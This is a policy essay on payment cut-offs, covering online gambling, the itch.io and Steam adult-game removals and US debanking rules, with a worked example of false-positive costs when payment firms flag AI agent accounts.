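The cut-off of payments to online gambling sites had a firmer legal basis than either of these, because Congress enacted it in the Unlawful Internet Gambling Enforcement Act of 2006. Many gambling sites were abroad, beyond the reach of American police, so the law targeted payments. It forbade the sites to accept payments for illegal bets, and regulations under it required banks and card networks to have reasonable procedures for blocking such payments. Issuing banks could block honestly labelled payments quite easily, because the card networks had a merchant code for gambling.

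PartyGaming, then the largest online poker company, left the United States at once. It gave up about three quarters of its revenue, and its shares lost more than half their value in a day. PokerStars and Full Tilt Poker stayed and took many of its customers. In April 2011 prosecutors charged the founders of both companies, alleging that they had disguised players' deposits as purchases from fake online shops and paid a struggling bank in Utah to process them.

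As payment processors became harder to find, Full Tilt credited players with about $130 million in deposits that it never collected from their banks, according to prosecutors. It could not repay everyone when it closed, and American players waited until February 2014 for their first refunds.

The 2006 law also hurt licensed gambling companies. New Jersey legalised online gambling in 2013, but a year later its regulator reported that only about 73 per cent of Visa payments and 44 per cent of Mastercard payments were going through. Many banks were still refusing every payment with the gambling code. The law gave them little reason to be more careful, because it protects a bank from lawsuits over blocking a payment it reasonably believed to be illegal. A bank may also face a penalty for letting an illegal bet through, but loses only a small fee by blocking a lawful one. A law requiring banks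 to block harmful AI agents would create the same incentive to block harmless ones unless it also penalised careless refusals.

### Steam and itch.io

The video game shops Steam and itch.io removed adult games in July 2025 after a campaign by Collective Shout, an Australian group that opposes pornography. The group had objected to *No Mercy*, a game about sexual violence that itch.io had banned in April. On 11 July, Collective Shout asked PayPal, Visa, Mastercard and three other payment companies to stop serving shops that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. 404 Media reports that Steam banned "certain kinds of adult content" four days later, and that itch.io delisted every game marked as adult on 23 July.

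In *Update on NSFW content* (2025), the founder of itch.io explained why the site hid all its adult games, without warning their creators, while its staff checked them. Steam approves each game before selling it, so its staff could pick out particular titles. But anyone can publish on itch.io, which had more than two million pages and could not trust creators to label them accurately. The site was also too small to resist pressure from payment companies. If PayPal had dropped it, many creators whose games had no adult content would have lost their payouts too. Itch.io didn't withhold money that creators had already earned.

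The hidden games included many that broke no law or payment rule, though nobody knows how much their creators lost in sales. Some early reports blamed the purge for removals it had not caused. PC Gamer corrected a claim in its article *Itch.io deindexes NSFW games* about *Consume Me*, an award-winning game that had been missing from the listings since 2018.

Finding out who had made the decision was just as hard. In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and said it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which runs Steam, replied that Mastercard had spoken to processors and acquiring banks but not to Valve, despite Valve's requests for direct contact. According to GamingOnLinux's *Mastercard release a statement about game stores, payment processors and adult content* (2025), the processors cited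 Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. SQ Magazine reports that this rule covers "brand-damaging" transactions as well as illegal ones.

Both companies could be telling the truth. Mastercard may have left the decision to banks, which then applied a vague rule cautiously because they would have to pay any fine. A game's creator has a contract with the shop but not with the processor, the bank or Mastercard, so none of those three owes the creator an explanation. Someone who runs an agent through an online marketplace would be in the same position.

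### Why famous cases can mislead

All four targets attracted lawyers, journalists or loyal customers. A small seller who loses a merchant account usually has none of these and may close without leaving a court ruling to study. The famous cases therefore probably make cut-offs look less effective than they usually are. They may also make mistaken cut-offs look more common than they are, because few people protest when a bank drops a fraudster, as banks did with many of the spam merchants.

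These targets faced other pressures at the same time as they lost payments. British police arrested Assange on 7 December 2010, and he spent the following year fighting extradition. American authorities had arrested executives of two other gambling companies in the months before PartyGaming left, so its directors had reason to fear prison as well as lost deposits. Backpage faced a Senate investigation and lawsuits from victims. We can't tell what any of these targets would have done if payment firms had been their only problem.

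### Punishment without a hearing

WikiLeaks complained that the blockade was "outside of any accountable, public process", in a statement quoted by TheBlaze (2011). The same objection applies to the removal of the games, whose creators lost sales under a rule they could not challenge. Courts did eventually help some of the people affected, but they were slow:

| Cut-off | What lawful users lost | First relief | Wait |
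|---|---|---|---|
| WikiLeaks | Donors could not give by card | Icelandic Supreme Court ruling | 28 months |
| Backpage | Advertisers could not pay by card | Ruling against the sheriff, though the cards did not return | 5 months |
| Full Tilt Poker | Players could not withdraw their money | First refunds | 34 months |
| itch.io | Creators' games disappeared from listings | Free adult games returned | 8 days |

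Itch.io quickly relisted the free games because it needed nobody else's permission. It expected paid games to take much longer and [began looking for other payment processors](GamingOnLinux).

Payment firms have good reason to freeze an account before a hearing, because a thief who was warned would probably empty it. But a firm can freeze money first and still give the account holder a fair chance to get it back. It could tell the operator the same day which rule and payments are at issue, and let someone who was not involved in the decision hear an appeal. If the firm had not confirmed a violation within, say, 14 days, it would have to release the money unless a court extended the hold.

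The European Union already requires part of this from online platforms. Under its Digital Services Act, a platform that suspends a user's payments for breaking its rules must give reasons, and all but the smallest platforms must offer an appeal. These duties do not apply to a card network or acquiring bank that pressures the platform.

Each safeguard has a drawback. Giving reasons for a cut-off helps cheats as well as honest sellers, since both learn what to change. An agent can write a thousand plausible appeals for almost nothing, so a firm might have to require an identified person to make each one. An honest operator could do that, but if an agent's operator had died, nobody could appeal for it, and its money would stay frozen until an heir or a court claimed it. Requiring a court order before every cut-off would protect lawful users best, but the order would often come too late to catch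 stolen money. Courts could instead decide on long or permanent measures and leave short holds to the firms.

### The American order on access to banking

Losing an account without a clear reason, often called debanking, has become a political issue in the United States. In August 2025 President Trump signed *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* (The White House, 2025), an executive order that calls for banks to base decisions on "individualized, objective, and risk-based analyses". It directs regulators to stop considering reputation risk, the danger that a customer will give a bank a bad name. It also requires lenders in a federal small-business programme to look for customers they wrongly dropped and offer to take them back, but it gives customers no right to sue.

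Under a rule that took effect in June 2026, two bank regulators, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), may no longer criticise a bank over reputation risk. They also may not encourage a bank to close an account because of the customer's politics, religion or protected speech, or solely because a lawful business is politically unpopular. In the published rule, FDIC (2026) reports that reputation-risk ratings had not helped predict which banks would fail. The Federal Trade Commission also warned Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about debanking, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026).

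In October the OCC reported on nine large banks after reviewing nearly 100,000 complaints. *Top regulator says big banks rejected customers over politics* (Brown, 2026) describes refusals that affected both sides of politics. PNC denied credit to a media company after employees objected to its conservative owners, and Capital One turned away abortion-rights groups and a gun-rights organisation. The OCC could not determine how common such refusals were. The law professor Adam Levitin had dismissed its preliminary findings of December 2025, arguing that the banks' conduct was "100% legal" and that the OCC had found extra scrutiny but no denials of service (Banking Dive). The October report names customers whom banks refused, which answers part of his objection, but it doesn't show that the refusals were illegal.

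Banks have continued to close accounts. Berry (2026), in *As banks close accounts, experts point to immigration crackdown*, reported in June that more than 20,000 consumers had abruptly lost their accounts in the preceding months. Experts believed banks were responding to the same administration's immigration policies.

A bank can still refuse a business run by an AI agent if it has evidence of fraud or frequent chargebacks. Refusing all such businesses would be harder to reconcile with the order's call for individual decisions, though a bank could argue, as JPMorgan Chase has, that it cannot verify whom an agent represents. Regulators have less freedom than banks, since the new rule would prevent the two agencies from urging banks to drop lawful agent businesses solely because AI agents had become politically unpopular.

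### Mistaken flags among a million agents

Even an unbiased test would wrongly flag many honest operators. Suppose a payment company serves 1,000,000 agent accounts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its test catches 95 per cent of the harmful accounts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It flags 950 harmful accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so fewer than 9 per cent of its flags are correct. For even half of the flags to be correct, the test would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest accounts.

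The cost of these mistakes depends on what the company does next. In this invented example, closing an honest account costs its operator $2,000 in lost business, while holding its payouts for seven days costs $50. A review takes an hour and costs $40. Reviewers close every harmful account they see and 2 per cent of the honest ones. Each harmful agent does $100 of damage a day until the company closes its account.

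| Response to a flag | Cost to honest operators | Cost of reviews | Damage before closure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close the account at once | $20.0 million | None | None | $20.0 million |
| Hold payouts for seven days, then decide | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $0.7 million | $2.0 million |

On these figures, immediate closure would be cheaper only if each harmful agent did more than about $2,800 of damage a day. Some agents might, for instance by breaking into other companies' computers, so the company could close accounts immediately only when it has evidence of that kind of harm. It could also run a second test before holding any money. If that test had the same error rates and used unrelated evidence, about 900 harmful accounts and 100 honest ones would fail both. A second test that used the same evidence would mostly repeat the first one's mistakes.

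Some losses are much larger than the average of $50. An honest agent that costs $60 a day to run and has $300 in savings would run out of money after five days of a seven-day hold. The company could avoid this by limiting the account instead, for example to $50 of sales a day. The honest agent would then lose $10 a day and could last until the review. But a harmful agent with the same costs and $1,000 in savings could keep running for 100 days under that limit, so the company would still need to finish its review promptly.
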